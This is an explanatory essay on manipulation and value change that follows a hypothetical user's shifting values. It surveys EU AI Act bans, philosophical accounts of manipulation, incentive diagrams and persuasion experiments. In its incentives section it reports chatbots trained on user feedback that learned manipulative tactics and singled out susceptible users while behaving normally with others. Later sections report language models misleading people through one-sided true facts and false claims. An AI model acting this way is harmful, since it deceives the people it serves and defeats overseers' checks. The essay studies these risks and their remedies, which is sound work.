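Article 5(1)(b) deals with weaknesses more directly. As the European Platform for Rehabilitation explains, it prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific socio-economic situation, again where this distorts people's behaviour and causes significant harm. Loneliness, guilt and a liking for praise are not included, so a system that exploited them would have to fall under the general ban on manipulative techniques to be prohibited.

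The Commission issued guidelines on these bans in February 2025. *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* explains that they are not binding and that the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what the law means. DLA Piper reports that, under the guidelines, a system can break the rule even if no human intended to deceive. But the harm requirement excludes many systems. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists examples that are unlikely to cause significant harm, including AI companions designed to make users more engaged, provided they don't manipulate or deceive, and systems that use subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. A philosopher who defines manipulation as hidden influence would count the smoking systems as manipulative.

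The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but the European Commission said the rules for enforcing them would take effect on 2 August 2026. In March 2026 the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight of the 27 member states on the Commission's list of national contact points. The Commission announced the start of enforcement that August in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Companies that break the bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026).

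The Act could apply to the chatbot or the video feed that changed Ana's values, but only if the change led her to a decision likely to cause significant harm. The money she moved would have gone to charity either way, but people in her city would lose grants and the new cause would gain them. A regulator might have to decide how far the gain made up for that loss before calling it a significant harm. Ana's AI could not make that comparison without judging between her old values and her new ones.

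## The influencer's intent, carelessness and incentives

Manipulation includes methods as different as trickery and nagging, so some philosophers have looked for their common feature in the influencer. Such an account would not have to find a fault in Ana's beliefs or reasoning. But her AI knows much less about the people who influenced her than about Ana, and the software behind her video feed may have no state of mind.

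### Recklessness and unconscious intent

Marcia Baron argued in "Manipulativeness" (2003) that being manipulative is a vice in Aristotle's sense, an excess with an opposite failing. Manipulative people go too far in trying to influence others, or do so in the wrong way, at the wrong time or for the wrong ends. People with the opposite vice hold back useful advice, or let a drunken guest drive home.

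The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that an excess of influence is enough to identify manipulation. Coercion is also excessive, and so is pressing rational arguments on someone who has every right to decide for herself and has said she doesn't want to hear them. If Ana's friend had gone on arguing after she asked him to stop, he would have shown the vice Baron describes, but Ana might still have found one of his arguments sound.

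In 2014 Baron described the manipulator's state of mind more exactly. A manipulator need only aim to get someone to do what he wants and be reckless about how he does it, and he need not be aware of this aim. This covers the sincere members of Ana's group, whom Belohrad's and Mills's definitions miss. They wanted her to join and gave no thought to what flattery and isolation might do to her judgment.

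In an example from Kate Manne, Joan sends extravagant gifts to relatives who, she thinks, pay her too little attention, and the gifts make them feel guilty. As Manne describes her, Joan seems to be trying to make them feel guilty without consciously intending to. Manne also suggests that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to. Anyone who thinks manipulation requires a conscious intention can deny that Joan is manipulative, but they may then have to say the same of young children, who often seem to manipulate their parents before they are capable of complicated plans.

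One of Noggle's early reasons for judging manipulation by the influencer's own standard was that people know their own intentions better than they know what is true or fitting. Joan's case also weakens this reason, because she may not know why she sends the gifts. If she doesn't, an AI that reads the cards she sends her relatives is unlikely to find out, since her presents and affectionate messages would look the same if she were merely generous.

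### Indifference to reasons

Michael Klenk defines manipulation by something the influencer lacks. According to Klenk, a person acts manipulatively if and only if two conditions hold:

- he aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method;
- he disregards whether that method will reveal to her any reasons she has for doing, thinking or feeling it.

On Klenk's definition, a manipulator chooses a method because it works, and would have chosen it even if it revealed no reasons at all. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) compares him to Harry Frankfurt's bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true, unlike a liar, who means to communicate something false. Green, Gorin's vote-seeking candidate, is therefore a manipulator on this definition, however good her arguments are.

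A manipulator in this sense may care deeply about whether the other person has good reasons. Parents often know that a small child has good reasons to go to bed, but they use whatever method works. They count as manipulators on Klenk's definition, as do officials who design nudges for people's own good. Klenk accepts this because he uses "manipulation" neutrally and suspects that it is often permissible. He first called his view an account of carelessness, but he now calls it indifference. Klenk (2024) explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that "carelessness" made people think of someone lazy, whereas many manipulators plan with great care.

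Klenk admits that he still has to explain what revealing a reason involves, and this is especially hard for values. If Williams is right, a film can reveal to Ana only reasons that connect with something she already cares about. Philosophers who think some reasons hold for everyone could say the film showed her the importance of a cause she had been blind to. An AI applying Klenk's definition to the film's director would have to take a side in that dispute, or at least decide which kind of reason he should have tried to reveal.

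### Influence without a human intention

When Ana watched her video feed, nobody intended her to take up the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different content, layouts and notifications and keeps whichever ones increase some target, such as time spent on a platform. Such an algorithm could end up using influences that people would readily call manipulative if a human had chosen them. Philosophers have proposed four ways to describe such a case.

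One view is that manipulation requires no intention or other state of mind. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, by Pepp, Sterken and colleagues, raises a difficulty for this view with the example of Daniel. Another person's behaviour floods Daniel with a desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a past relationship. The desire bypasses his rational decision-making, but the other person has not manipulated him. Pepp and her co-authors are optimistic that they can revise the view to include algorithms and exclude Daniel's case.

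A theorist could instead hold that manipulation requires intention, as Hanna, Gorin and Renzo do, and conclude that the feed did not manipulate Ana. This keeps "manipulation" close to what it ordinarily means between people, but Ana's AI would still have to decide how much weight her new value deserves.

One compromise is that manipulation in the full sense requires intention, but machines can manipulate in a looser sense. The encyclopedia attributes this position to Pepp and her co-authors, and adds that Sven Nyholm speaks of "manipulation-like" influences. This settles what to call the feed's influence, but the AI still needs to know whether a value produced by manipulation-like influence is as doubtful as one produced by manipulation.

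The remaining answer is that indifference is enough to make influence manipulative. Klenk applies it to YouTube's "watch next" recommendations. The system's function is to keep people watching, and the aim of showing them reasons to watch a video plays no part in how it selects one. Because Klenk speaks of functions, he doesn't need to find anyone's intention. A website that makes subscriptions hard to cancel has the function of locking customers in, even if no one at the company planned it. But in 2022 he was unsure whether a machine could be careless, since perhaps only something capable of care can be. The encyclopedia mentions a variant that avoids this problem by placing the fault with designers who did not take enough care to prevent manipulative influence. On that variant, two identical feeds could change Ana's values in the same way, but only the one with careless designers would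 have manipulated her.

Indifference is also very common in software. If the feed had led Ana to careful lectures, it would have selected them because they kept her watching, just as it would the most lurid videos. Klenk recognises the danger of classing too many generative AI systems as manipulative. He suggests comparing the method an influencer chose with the one it would have chosen if it had aimed to reveal reasons. That comparison could help Ana's AI. If someone who wanted to inform her would have recommended much the same videos, the feed's indifference made little difference to what she saw.

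In *The Ethics of Generative AI*, a survey from December 2025, Klenk argues that generative AI invites users to treat its output as if an agent with intentions had produced it, even when they know otherwise. People therefore find it natural to apply words such as "persuasion" and "manipulation" to these systems, regardless of how the systems work internally. Ana may have taken the chatbot's choice of facts for a thoughtful friend's judgment about what mattered, and given those facts more weight than she would have given search results. Klenk adds that a good aim, such as healthier behaviour, doesn't remove the ethical problem if the system bypasses people's reasoning or consent. He also warns that people who routinely rely on persuasive systems may become worse at judging for themselves.

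### Incentives in a causal diagram

In *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), the computer scientists Kenton, Everitt and colleagues proposed a definition of manipulation that is meant to apply to machines and does not mention intent. On this definition, a system manipulates someone if her response benefits the system and comes about because the system bypassed her rational deliberation, gave her a faulty mental state or put her under pressure. The definition combines the bypassing, trickery and pressure accounts. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that it was broad enough to include harmless things, such as a story that plays on the emotions.

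Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, separated four possible elements of a definition of manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to behave in some way if that increases its reward during training. It has an intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect its objective. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. They discuss a definition of harm on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. That definition is hard to use when the action changed her values, since her old and new values may disagree about whether she is better off.

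Researchers often study incentives with a causal influence diagram, a drawing in which arrows show what affects what. It has decision nodes for the system's choices, structure nodes for relevant facts about the world, and utility nodes for what the designers train the system to maximise. In a minimal diagram of Ana's feed, the decision node is which videos to show, the structure node is Ana's preferences, and the utility node is the number of times she clicks. One arrow runs directly from the videos to the clicks, because she clicks on what she already likes. Another runs from the videos to her preferences, and a third from her preferences to the clicks.

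A system has an instrumental control incentive over something if a path leads from its decision through that thing to its utility. The feed has such an incentive over Ana's preferences, because it can get more clicks by changing them. Suppose it shows her ten videos a day for two days. If they are about gardening, she clicks on six a day, for a total of 12. If they are about the new cause, she clicks on only four the first day, but watching them changes her preferences enough that she clicks on nine the next day, for a total of 13. A system that maximises clicks over both days will therefore show her the videos about the cause, while one that considers only the first day will show her gardening.

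A system with an incentive to change people's preferences may not act on it, because it may have had too little data or training to learn that doing so helps it meet its objective. A system can also manipulate without an incentive, since a language model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating human writing. Carroll and colleagues therefore discuss intent as a sign that a system reliably acts on its incentives. One promising test is to change how a person responds and see whether the system adapts. If Ana stopped reacting to upsetting videos and the feed switched to flattering ones that maintained its influence over her, the switch would suggest something like planning. The operator could run this experiment, but Ana's AI probably could not.

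*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to remove the incentive. The designers identify a "delicate" part of the world that the system should not use as a means to its ends, such as a user's preferences, and reward the system only for effects that do not pass through that part. In Ana's case, they would count the clicks she would have made if her preferences had developed naturally. If those preferences would not have changed, the videos about the cause earn 4 clicks a day, or 8 in total, so the system chooses gardening, which earns 12.

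This removes the reward for changing Ana, but it doesn't prevent the change. If she had clicked on seven out of ten videos about the cause from the beginning, the videos would have earned 14 clicks even with her preferences held fixed, so the feed would have shown them to her, and her values might have shifted as a side effect. Designers also have to decide how her preferences would have developed naturally. They can't use her starting preferences, since people change without being manipulated, and many changes are improvements. It may also be unclear how to draw the diagram, because preferences and beliefs are hard to separate into different nodes.

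Later work gives more reason to worry about incentives. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to win approval from simulated users. The chatbots learned manipulative tactics, and even when only 2 per cent of the users were susceptible, they learned to target those users and behave normally with the rest. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) proposed a different remedy, *MONA*, which rewards an agent for each step separately, based on how good an overseer expects that step to turn out. The agent therefore gains nothing from a long strategy the overseer doesn't understand. The method is aimed at systems that exploit flaws in their reward, and it relies on the overseer's judgment.

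### From the influencer to the value

These definitions and diagrams were designed to assess influencers, and Klenk says that his account of manipulative action does not explain what it is to be manipulated. He separately proposes that a mental state is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. Othello's belief is manipulated because Iago wronged him, and it would be just as manipulated if Iago were a machine. If a bad dream had convinced Othello that Desdemona was unfaithful, his belief would have been false but not manipulated.

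The words "in the right way" are meant to exclude cases like one from the philosopher David Enoch. Kidnappers lock a woman in a cellar with almost nothing in it but a piano. She plays to pass the time and develops a passion for it. Her captivity is a grave injustice, but her love of the piano is not manipulated. Klenk argues that this is because the passion would also have arisen in similar circumstances without the injustice. He contrasts her with a woman Martha Nussbaum describes, Vasanti, who came to regard abuse as a normal part of a woman's life after years in an abusive marriage.

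This account depends on the value's history rather than anyone's motives, so it is closer to what Ana's AI needs. It doesn't require a view about which cause is better, but it does require a theory of people's rights. If the group lied to Ana to separate her from her friends, it wronged her on almost any theory. The feed is harder to judge. Klenk supposes that people have a right to the truth and says that recommenders which make false beliefs more likely help to violate it, but Ana's feed may have shown her only accurate videos. The account also implies that some welcome values are manipulated. Klenk treats indifference to someone's reasons as a minor injustice, so parents who quietly left good books around the house may have manipulated their son into loving literature. Klenk could reply that the injustice was trivial and the result good, but then the AI would need another way to decide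 when a manipulated value should count for less.

The influencer's motives are an even less reliable guide. Years later, Ana's AI may have no way of learning what a member of the group was thinking, and the member may not know either. People with excellent motives can do serious damage, as when sincere believers keep a recruit awake all night to save her soul. Someone with bad motives can also give a good argument. If Ana's friend had secretly taken money from the new cause to win her over, any argument that Ana had tested for herself would be just as strong.

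His motives would matter more if she had relied on his word. Suppose he had told her what he saw on a visit to the new cause's projects, and she could not check it. Learning that he was paid would give her good reason to doubt his report and reconsider any value that depended on it. The more she relied on trust rather than on reasons she could assess, therefore, the more weight Ana's AI should give to motives.

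Incentives are often easier to discover than motives, because a company may openly say that it sells advertising and wants people to keep watching. But the company behind Ana's feed had the same incentive with all its viewers, including those whose values never changed and those who would have come to care about the same things by reading a newspaper. The incentive gives Ana's AI a reason to look at what she watched, but it would then have to judge whether those videos had informed or misled her.

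## True arguments that mislead

Ana's chatbot told her only true things, and she drew valid inferences from them. Cases like this are the hardest to classify as argument or manipulation, because each part of the influence looks like rational persuasion. If something went wrong, the fault lay in how the chatbot chose what to tell her.

### Implication, selection and search

*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney 2024) describes several ways to mislead people with true statements. One is to imply something false. A politician who knows that his plan will raise everyone's taxes can say that "some people may have to pay higher taxes", which is true but implies that other people won't. Another is to select unrepresentative facts. A news channel can report crime after crime by members of one group, leading viewers to think the group is unusually criminal even though no reporter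 has said so.

An AI can treat false implication much like a lie, since it can state the implied belief and check it against the facts. Selective use of facts is harder to judge because it depends on what the speaker left out. *JANUS* (2026), which evaluates how language models distort information while staying factually grounded, cites research showing that presentation, including the order of arguments and the precision of numbers, also affects how people interpret true statements.

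A persuader can also search through many arguments for the one that moves a particular listener. Suppose a thousand arguments for Ana's new cause are equally weak, and she misjudges the strength of each at random but is right on average. The persuader shows her only the argument that will impress her most. If her errors follow a bell curve, the most impressive of 12 arguments will seem about 1.6 standard deviations stronger than it is, and the most impressive of a thousand about 3.2. She could examine that argument in good faith and still overrate it. Wei Dai worries about an extreme version of this problem, in which an AI might search for the inputs on which human judgment fails.

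In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a small search of this kind. At every turn a chatbot wrote 12 or 20 replies, and the system sent the one that a trained model predicted would most change the person's opinion on a political issue. This made open-source models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive, but it added only about 0.6 points for models that companies such as OpenAI had already trained extensively. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added about 0.4 points. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Looking for the argument that suits one person has so far brought small gains. These experiments didn't test a system that had known Ana for years and could search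 thousands of arguments, which might do better.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Economists have studied how much a persuader can influence a decision by controlling what evidence exists, without hiding or misstating any of it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 50 per cent. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, but must by law report the full result.

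If the prosecutor didn't investigate, the judge would acquit everyone. If he used a perfect test, she would convict only the guilty, who are 30 of every hundred defendants. He gets more convictions with a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A flagged defendant is then guilty with probability 0.5, which is just enough for her to convict. She convicts 60 people, half of them innocent, although she reasons perfectly and knows that the prosecutor designed the test to secure convictions.

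The prosecutor benefits because the judge convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. She would acquit a defendant whose probability of guilt was 0.3, so he loses nothing by proving that 40 of the defendants are innocent. That proof raises the probability for the other 60 to 0.5, so she convicts them.

When a listener knows how a persuader produced the evidence, her beliefs after hearing it must average out to the belief she started with. In 60 per cent of cases the judge's probability of guilt rises to 0.5, and in the other 40 per cent it falls to 0, so the average is still 0.3. A persuader can therefore raise a listener's probability from *p* to at least *q* no more than *p*/*q* of the time. The prosecutor reaches that limit, since 0.3/0.5 is 60 per cent. If the judge convicted only at 0.9, the prosecutor could get at most a third of defendants convicted.

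By her own standard, the judge does no worse with the test than without it. She decides 70 of 100 cases correctly, as many as if she had acquitted everyone. But a perfect test would have let her decide all 100 correctly, and 30 innocent people go to prison because the prosecutor preferred a worse one. One can object to his choice of test without faulting her reasoning. Language models can use the same strategy. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) applies this framework to them and reports that stronger models, such as DeepSeek-R1, gain substantially more from it.

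### Ten facts on one side

Ana's position was worse than the judge's if she didn't know how the chatbot chose its facts. Suppose she first thought a claim about the new cause was as likely to be true as false. The chatbot then gave her ten independent facts, each favouring the claim by 1.5 to 1. Together they give odds of 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so she became about 98 per cent confident. But ten other facts of equal weight pointed the other way, and hearing all twenty would have left her at even odds.

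Ana's arithmetic was correct, but she mistook the ten facts for a fair sample. If she had known that the chatbot would report only favourable facts, and could have found ten whether or not the claim was true, she would have had no reason to change her mind. The limit on the prosecutor does not protect her, because it holds only when the listener knows how the persuader works, and a chatbot that hides its selection can bring her to 98 per cent every time.

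The main accounts of manipulation classify these cases differently. On the hidden-influence account, the prosecutor does not manipulate the judge, since she knows everything about his method, but the chatbot manipulates Ana if she could not easily have discovered that it was choosing one side. The trickery account also counts only the chatbot as manipulative, because the judge's belief is exactly as strong as the evidence warrants, while Ana falsely believes that she has heard a fair sample. Neither case is manipulation on the pressure account, or on the impairment reading of the bypassing account, since both women could think as well as ever. On Klenk's indifference account, both persuaders are probably manipulative, because each chose a method for its effect, regardless of what reasons it would reveal.

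The trickery account is the most useful of these to Ana's AI. The AI can ask her whether she thought the chatbot was telling her all the relevant facts, and it can look for the missing ones without deciding which cause is better. If she had known that the chatbot was an advocate and allowed for that, its omissions would be a much weaker reason for doubt. By contrast, the judge's AI should leave her estimate alone and ask for a better test.

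Searching through arguments for the best one is harder to condemn on the trickery account. Ana may know that the persuader did this and still give his argument too much weight. But if the argument is about how much the cause matters, calling that weight excessive raises the same difficulty as calling her horror at the documentary excessive.

Telling people that arguments may be selected to favour one side seems to help, though it can also make them discount sound arguments. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested warnings that language models may emphasise one side of an issue. Some participants also learned which way the researchers had told the model to push them. But in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers told ChatGPT to argue for the consensus view of academic economists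 without deceiving anyone. It persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased. A listener who knows that a speaker is partisan still has to work out how much to discount what the speaker says.

### Experiments on beliefs

Experiments on AI persuasion have mostly measured factual beliefs or political attitudes. The experiments on factual beliefs are the best evidence of how far the truth limits a persuader, because researchers can check who was right.

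For *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people as quiz takers or persuaders and paid both for success. When the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer, quiz takers chose it 89 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for human persuaders. When it argued for the wrong answer, they followed it 46 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for humans. Both kinds of persuader did much better when they argued for the right answer, but the model's advantage over humans was larger when it argued for the wrong one. Its influence faded as the quiz went on, which suggests that people were learning to distrust it.

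Persuaders who are free to lie seldom rely only on misleading truths. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined 3,563 conversations and found only 51, or 1.4 per cent, in which a persuader made misleading statements without any false ones. The count is uncertain because judges agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category. It is also weak evidence about persuaders who must avoid falsehoods, such as companies with legal departments.

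Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested that restriction in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model. About nine in ten of these theories were false. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against.

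In another experiment, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues told the standard model to use only accurate arguments. When arguing against the theories, it was about as effective as before, lowering belief by 11 points, but when arguing for them it now raised belief by only 4.6 points. In about 15 per cent of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not really do so, and often argued against the theory as it set out the facts. When it did follow its instructions, it still misled people, keeping about 64 per cent of the standard model's effect. It did so largely by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, although about 6 per cent of its claims were still plainly false.

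### Experiments on political attitudes

Having to tell the truth may restrict persuaders less on political questions, where each side usually has many accurate facts to choose from. In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Models told simply to be persuasive moved people 8.3 points towards the model's position on a 100-point scale. Telling the models to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6, while telling them to appeal to the person's moral values lowered it to below 8.3. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

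Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and rated 81 per cent as accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. For one version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims, because a model told to invent information was no more persuasive. If so, a persuader who made only true claims about policy might be almost as persuasive.

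In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in an election. The experiments took place during presidential elections in the United States and Poland and a federal election in Canada. The conversations changed people's preferences between the candidates more than traditional video advertisements typically do, and roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, so its influence did not depend on hiding that aim. But the models' accuracy was uneven even though the researchers had told them to be truthful, and people who know they are talking to an advocate may not know which of its claims are false.

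*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and humans, though it covered few studies. The newest large study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI systems moved opinion on British policy questions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and researched them for about eight hours. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed, which also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

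People were also poor at telling which claims were accurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners felt he had lied. A line between rational persuasion and manipulation that relied on listeners to reject bad evidence would have given them little protection.

One of the experiments, like Ana's case, concerned giving. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. When the researchers offered people a new bonus about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either. The effect of AI on policy attitudes also fell, from 12.9 points to 1.9, after five to ten months. A single conversation can evidently change what people say and give without producing much lasting change in their values. If Ana still held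 her new value a year after one talk with the chatbot, something else had probably helped sustain it, such as further conversations or her own reflection.

### Experiments on moral views

A few experiments come closer to measuring values. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 124 people to judge 20 moral dilemmas. In half of them, a harmful act would produce the best overall result, and in the others it would not. Comparing the two sets of answers gives separate estimates of how strongly people reject harmful acts on principle and how strongly they favour the best consequences. A week later, participants discussed each dilemma with a chatbot that reasoned either from moral rules or from consequences.

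Each chatbot moved people towards its own outlook. Immediately afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their attachment to rules and 0.98 in their concern for consequences. Two weeks later, when people judged the dilemmas alone, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. In a second experiment with 274 Americans, the chatbot that reasoned from rules strengthened people's attachment to rules. This stronger attachment was associated with less support for policies they had not discussed with the chatbot, on matters such as abortion and vaccination. That suggests their general outlook changed, rather than just a few answers. But the follow-up in the first experiment used the same dilemmas, so people may partly have remembered their earlier conclusions. Two weeks is also short compared with the months over which policy attitudes faded.

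In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a nine-point scale of immorality. A chatbot then tried to make them more lenient about acts they had rated above five and stricter about those below five. High ratings fell from an average of about 7.5 to 7.0 and low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and the changes were still there two weeks later.

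A weakness of this design is that extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people repeat them, even without persuasion, and the chatbot always pushed in that direction. The comparison conversations, which avoided moral topics, involved a mixture of high and low ratings, so their average could have stayed stable even if individual ratings drifted. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded this explanation, but with so few participants the result needs repeating. The experiment also measured less than the title implies, since a person can judge an act less harshly without caring any less about fairness.

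### Any value by acceptable steps

Cohen's Daphne led Gabby from one option to another by reasonable steps without revealing where they were going. A far more skilled persuader might do the same with values. He might search the true considerations for one that Ana would accept at each step, and so lead her to almost any value he liked. If he could just as easily have led her to the opposite value, her agreement to each step would be poor evidence that the final value was her own.

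Lyu and colleagues' experiment shows a modest version of this. Their two chatbots ran on the same model, discussed the same dilemmas, and moved people in opposite directions. Participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot, so chance influenced which moral outlook they moved towards. But moving people part of the way towards one of two familiar outlooks is very different from leading them to any value at all.

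One reply is that every step in an argument can be acceptable while the whole is not. If an argument has 20 steps, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that all of them are sound is about 36 per cent. A careful listener can therefore find each step plausible and still doubt the conclusion. She can also compare the conclusion with what she believed at the start, if she notices how much her view has changed. These checks protect her better when each step is a matter of fact than when the steps only change how much she cares about something.

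Relying on true reasons also limits what a persuader can convince people of. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, telling the model to be accurate led it to make some arguments against the theory it was meant to promote. If Bernard Williams was right, a person's existing motivations set a further limit. *Risks from AI persuasion* makes an evolutionary argument that people are unlikely to have many weaknesses a stranger could easily exploit, because our ancestors would have gained from both manipulating others and resisting manipulation.

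That argument applies mainly to short encounters with people one has no reason to trust. According to the same essay, a persuader can succeed without winning someone over permanently in one attempt, as long as he becomes the source she trusts most and makes sure she returns before the effect wears off. Facts would restrain him less when the subject is Ana's values than when it is a conspiracy theory, because the suffering that each cause relieves is real, and he could describe one kind accurately for months without mentioning the other.

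These replies make it doubtful that anyone could use true statements and sound reasoning to lead a person to *any* value. But a skilled persuader may well be able to use them to lead Ana to any of several worthwhile causes. Her AI therefore cannot treat a value as legitimate merely because she accepted each step towards it. It also needs to check what opposing arguments she heard.

### Equally able opposition

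An obvious remedy for one-sided argument is to let an equally able persuader argue the other side. In the example of the ten facts, an opponent who supplied the ten missing ones would bring Ana back to even odds. In the courtroom, a defence lawyer who could order a perfect test for the 60 flagged defendants would free the 30 innocent ones. The political scientist Lisa Argyle makes the general point in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (2025) that people can be expected to follow the better argument only if they can consider reliable information about many positions.

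The closest experimental evidence comes from Costello and colleagues. After the model without safeguards had raised people's belief in a conspiracy theory, the researchers told them the model had misled them and used a second conversation to rebut its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. In a later experiment, similar corrections left beliefs largely intact when the first model had argued against the theory, so the corrections did more than reverse whatever people had heard last. But they came immediately, rebutted particular falsehoods and exposed the deception. Someone arguing against Ana's chatbot would have no false claims to rebut and would have to show her what was missing.

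Equal skill doesn't guarantee a fair result either. Suppose twenty facts of equal weight favour a claim and five oppose it. If two advocates each have time to present only five facts, they will leave Ana at even odds, although the full evidence favours the claim by more than 400 to 1. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the number of claims a persuader made predicted influence better than the number of accurate claims did. Two tireless AI advocates might therefore cancel each other out even if one had a much stronger case. Tarsney adds that rivals may not be equally skilled, since one political party might get access to a leading system a few months before the other.

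The remedy still gives Ana's AI useful evidence about her values. If she keeps her new value after a capable opponent has argued for her old programmes, and she can explain what she found unconvincing, one-sided information is less likely to be the reason she holds it. If she changes back, the AI has to consider whether the opponent corrected an imbalance or was just more persuasive. A debate between her old cause and her new one would still be selective, because neither advocate would have any reason to mention a third cause.

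## Tests based on what the person would endorse

Advocates for Ana's old cause and for her new one would each leave things out. Suppose instead that somebody showed her everything relevant to both causes and gave her time to think. Her AI could then assess whether an influence had moved her towards or away from what she would choose in that position. It would not need to know how the influence worked or what anyone intended to apply this test.

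### Tarsney's test

Tarsney proposes a test of this kind for statements by AI systems. He describes a person as being in "semi-ideal conditions" if she has seen all the available information relevant to a choice and has had enough time to think about it, given its difficulty. Available information is whatever humanity has on record, for example on the public internet. A statement is manipulative if it tends to make a person give up the option she would otherwise have chosen for one that she would, in semi-ideal conditions, consider worse.

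These conditions are less demanding than the ideal ones philosophers often imagine, because the person does not have to know every fact, draw the right conclusions from the records or reason well. Tarsney keeps the demands low because nobody can observe what a perfectly rational and fully informed person would choose, so anyone who claimed to know could pass off their own opinion as that person's choice. But researchers could put real people in something close to semi-ideal conditions and see what they decide.

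In this test, the informed Ana endorses a choice if she would recommend it for the actual Ana, even if she would not make that choice herself. For example, an Ana who had read everything about the new cause would not need to commission a study of it, but she might still think that the actual Ana, who has read very little, should commission one.

Tarsney has a parallel test for belief, on which a statement is deceptive if it tends to leave a person's belief further from the one she would endorse in semi-ideal conditions. Suppose Ana gives a claim about the new cause a probability of 0.5, and would give it 0.6 if she had seen all the evidence. A message that moves her to 0.75 misleads her, even though it moves her in the right direction, because she ends up 0.15 from her informed belief instead of 0.1. A message that moves her to 0.65 does not mislead her, because she ends up only 0.05 away.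 A message that lowers her belief to 0.45 also misleads her. For questions with more than two possible answers, Tarsney suggests using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, which classifies these three messages the same way.

The test easily handles some cases that were difficult for the other accounts. The chatbot that gave Ana ten true facts on one side deceived her, because it moved her far from the even odds she would have reached with all twenty facts. Ms Jackson's doctor manipulated her, since she would have demanded the treatment if he had mentioned the survival rate and given her time to think. The doctor who worded the options so that a depressed patient would act on her own considered judgment did not manipulate her.

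However, a test that ignores methods also permits some bad ones. A lie that moved Ana from 0.5 to 0.6 would not count as deceptive, and a guilt trip that pushed her into a choice she would endorse would not count as manipulative. Conversely, a friend who honestly told her about an unusual case might mislead her. Tarsney accepts that his test is based on outcomes. He points out that a person may trust an adviser so completely that she acts on the advice without deliberating. He thinks what matters is whether she would endorse the result on informed reflection.

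### Why the standard is relative to the person

An objective test would instead depend on whether a statement led someone to a false belief or a harmful choice. Tarsney rejects this because it would permit, and perhaps even require, AI systems to deceive people for their own good. An AI could hide evidence about the side effects of vaccines to lead people to the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe, or exaggerate the psychological benefits of giving to charity to make people more generous. Distinguishing such well-meant deception from malign deception would require controversial judgments about what is rational and what is good. In practice, AI systems would promote the beliefs and values of their developers or regulators. He adds that deception is usually unnecessary where these judgments are uncontroversial.

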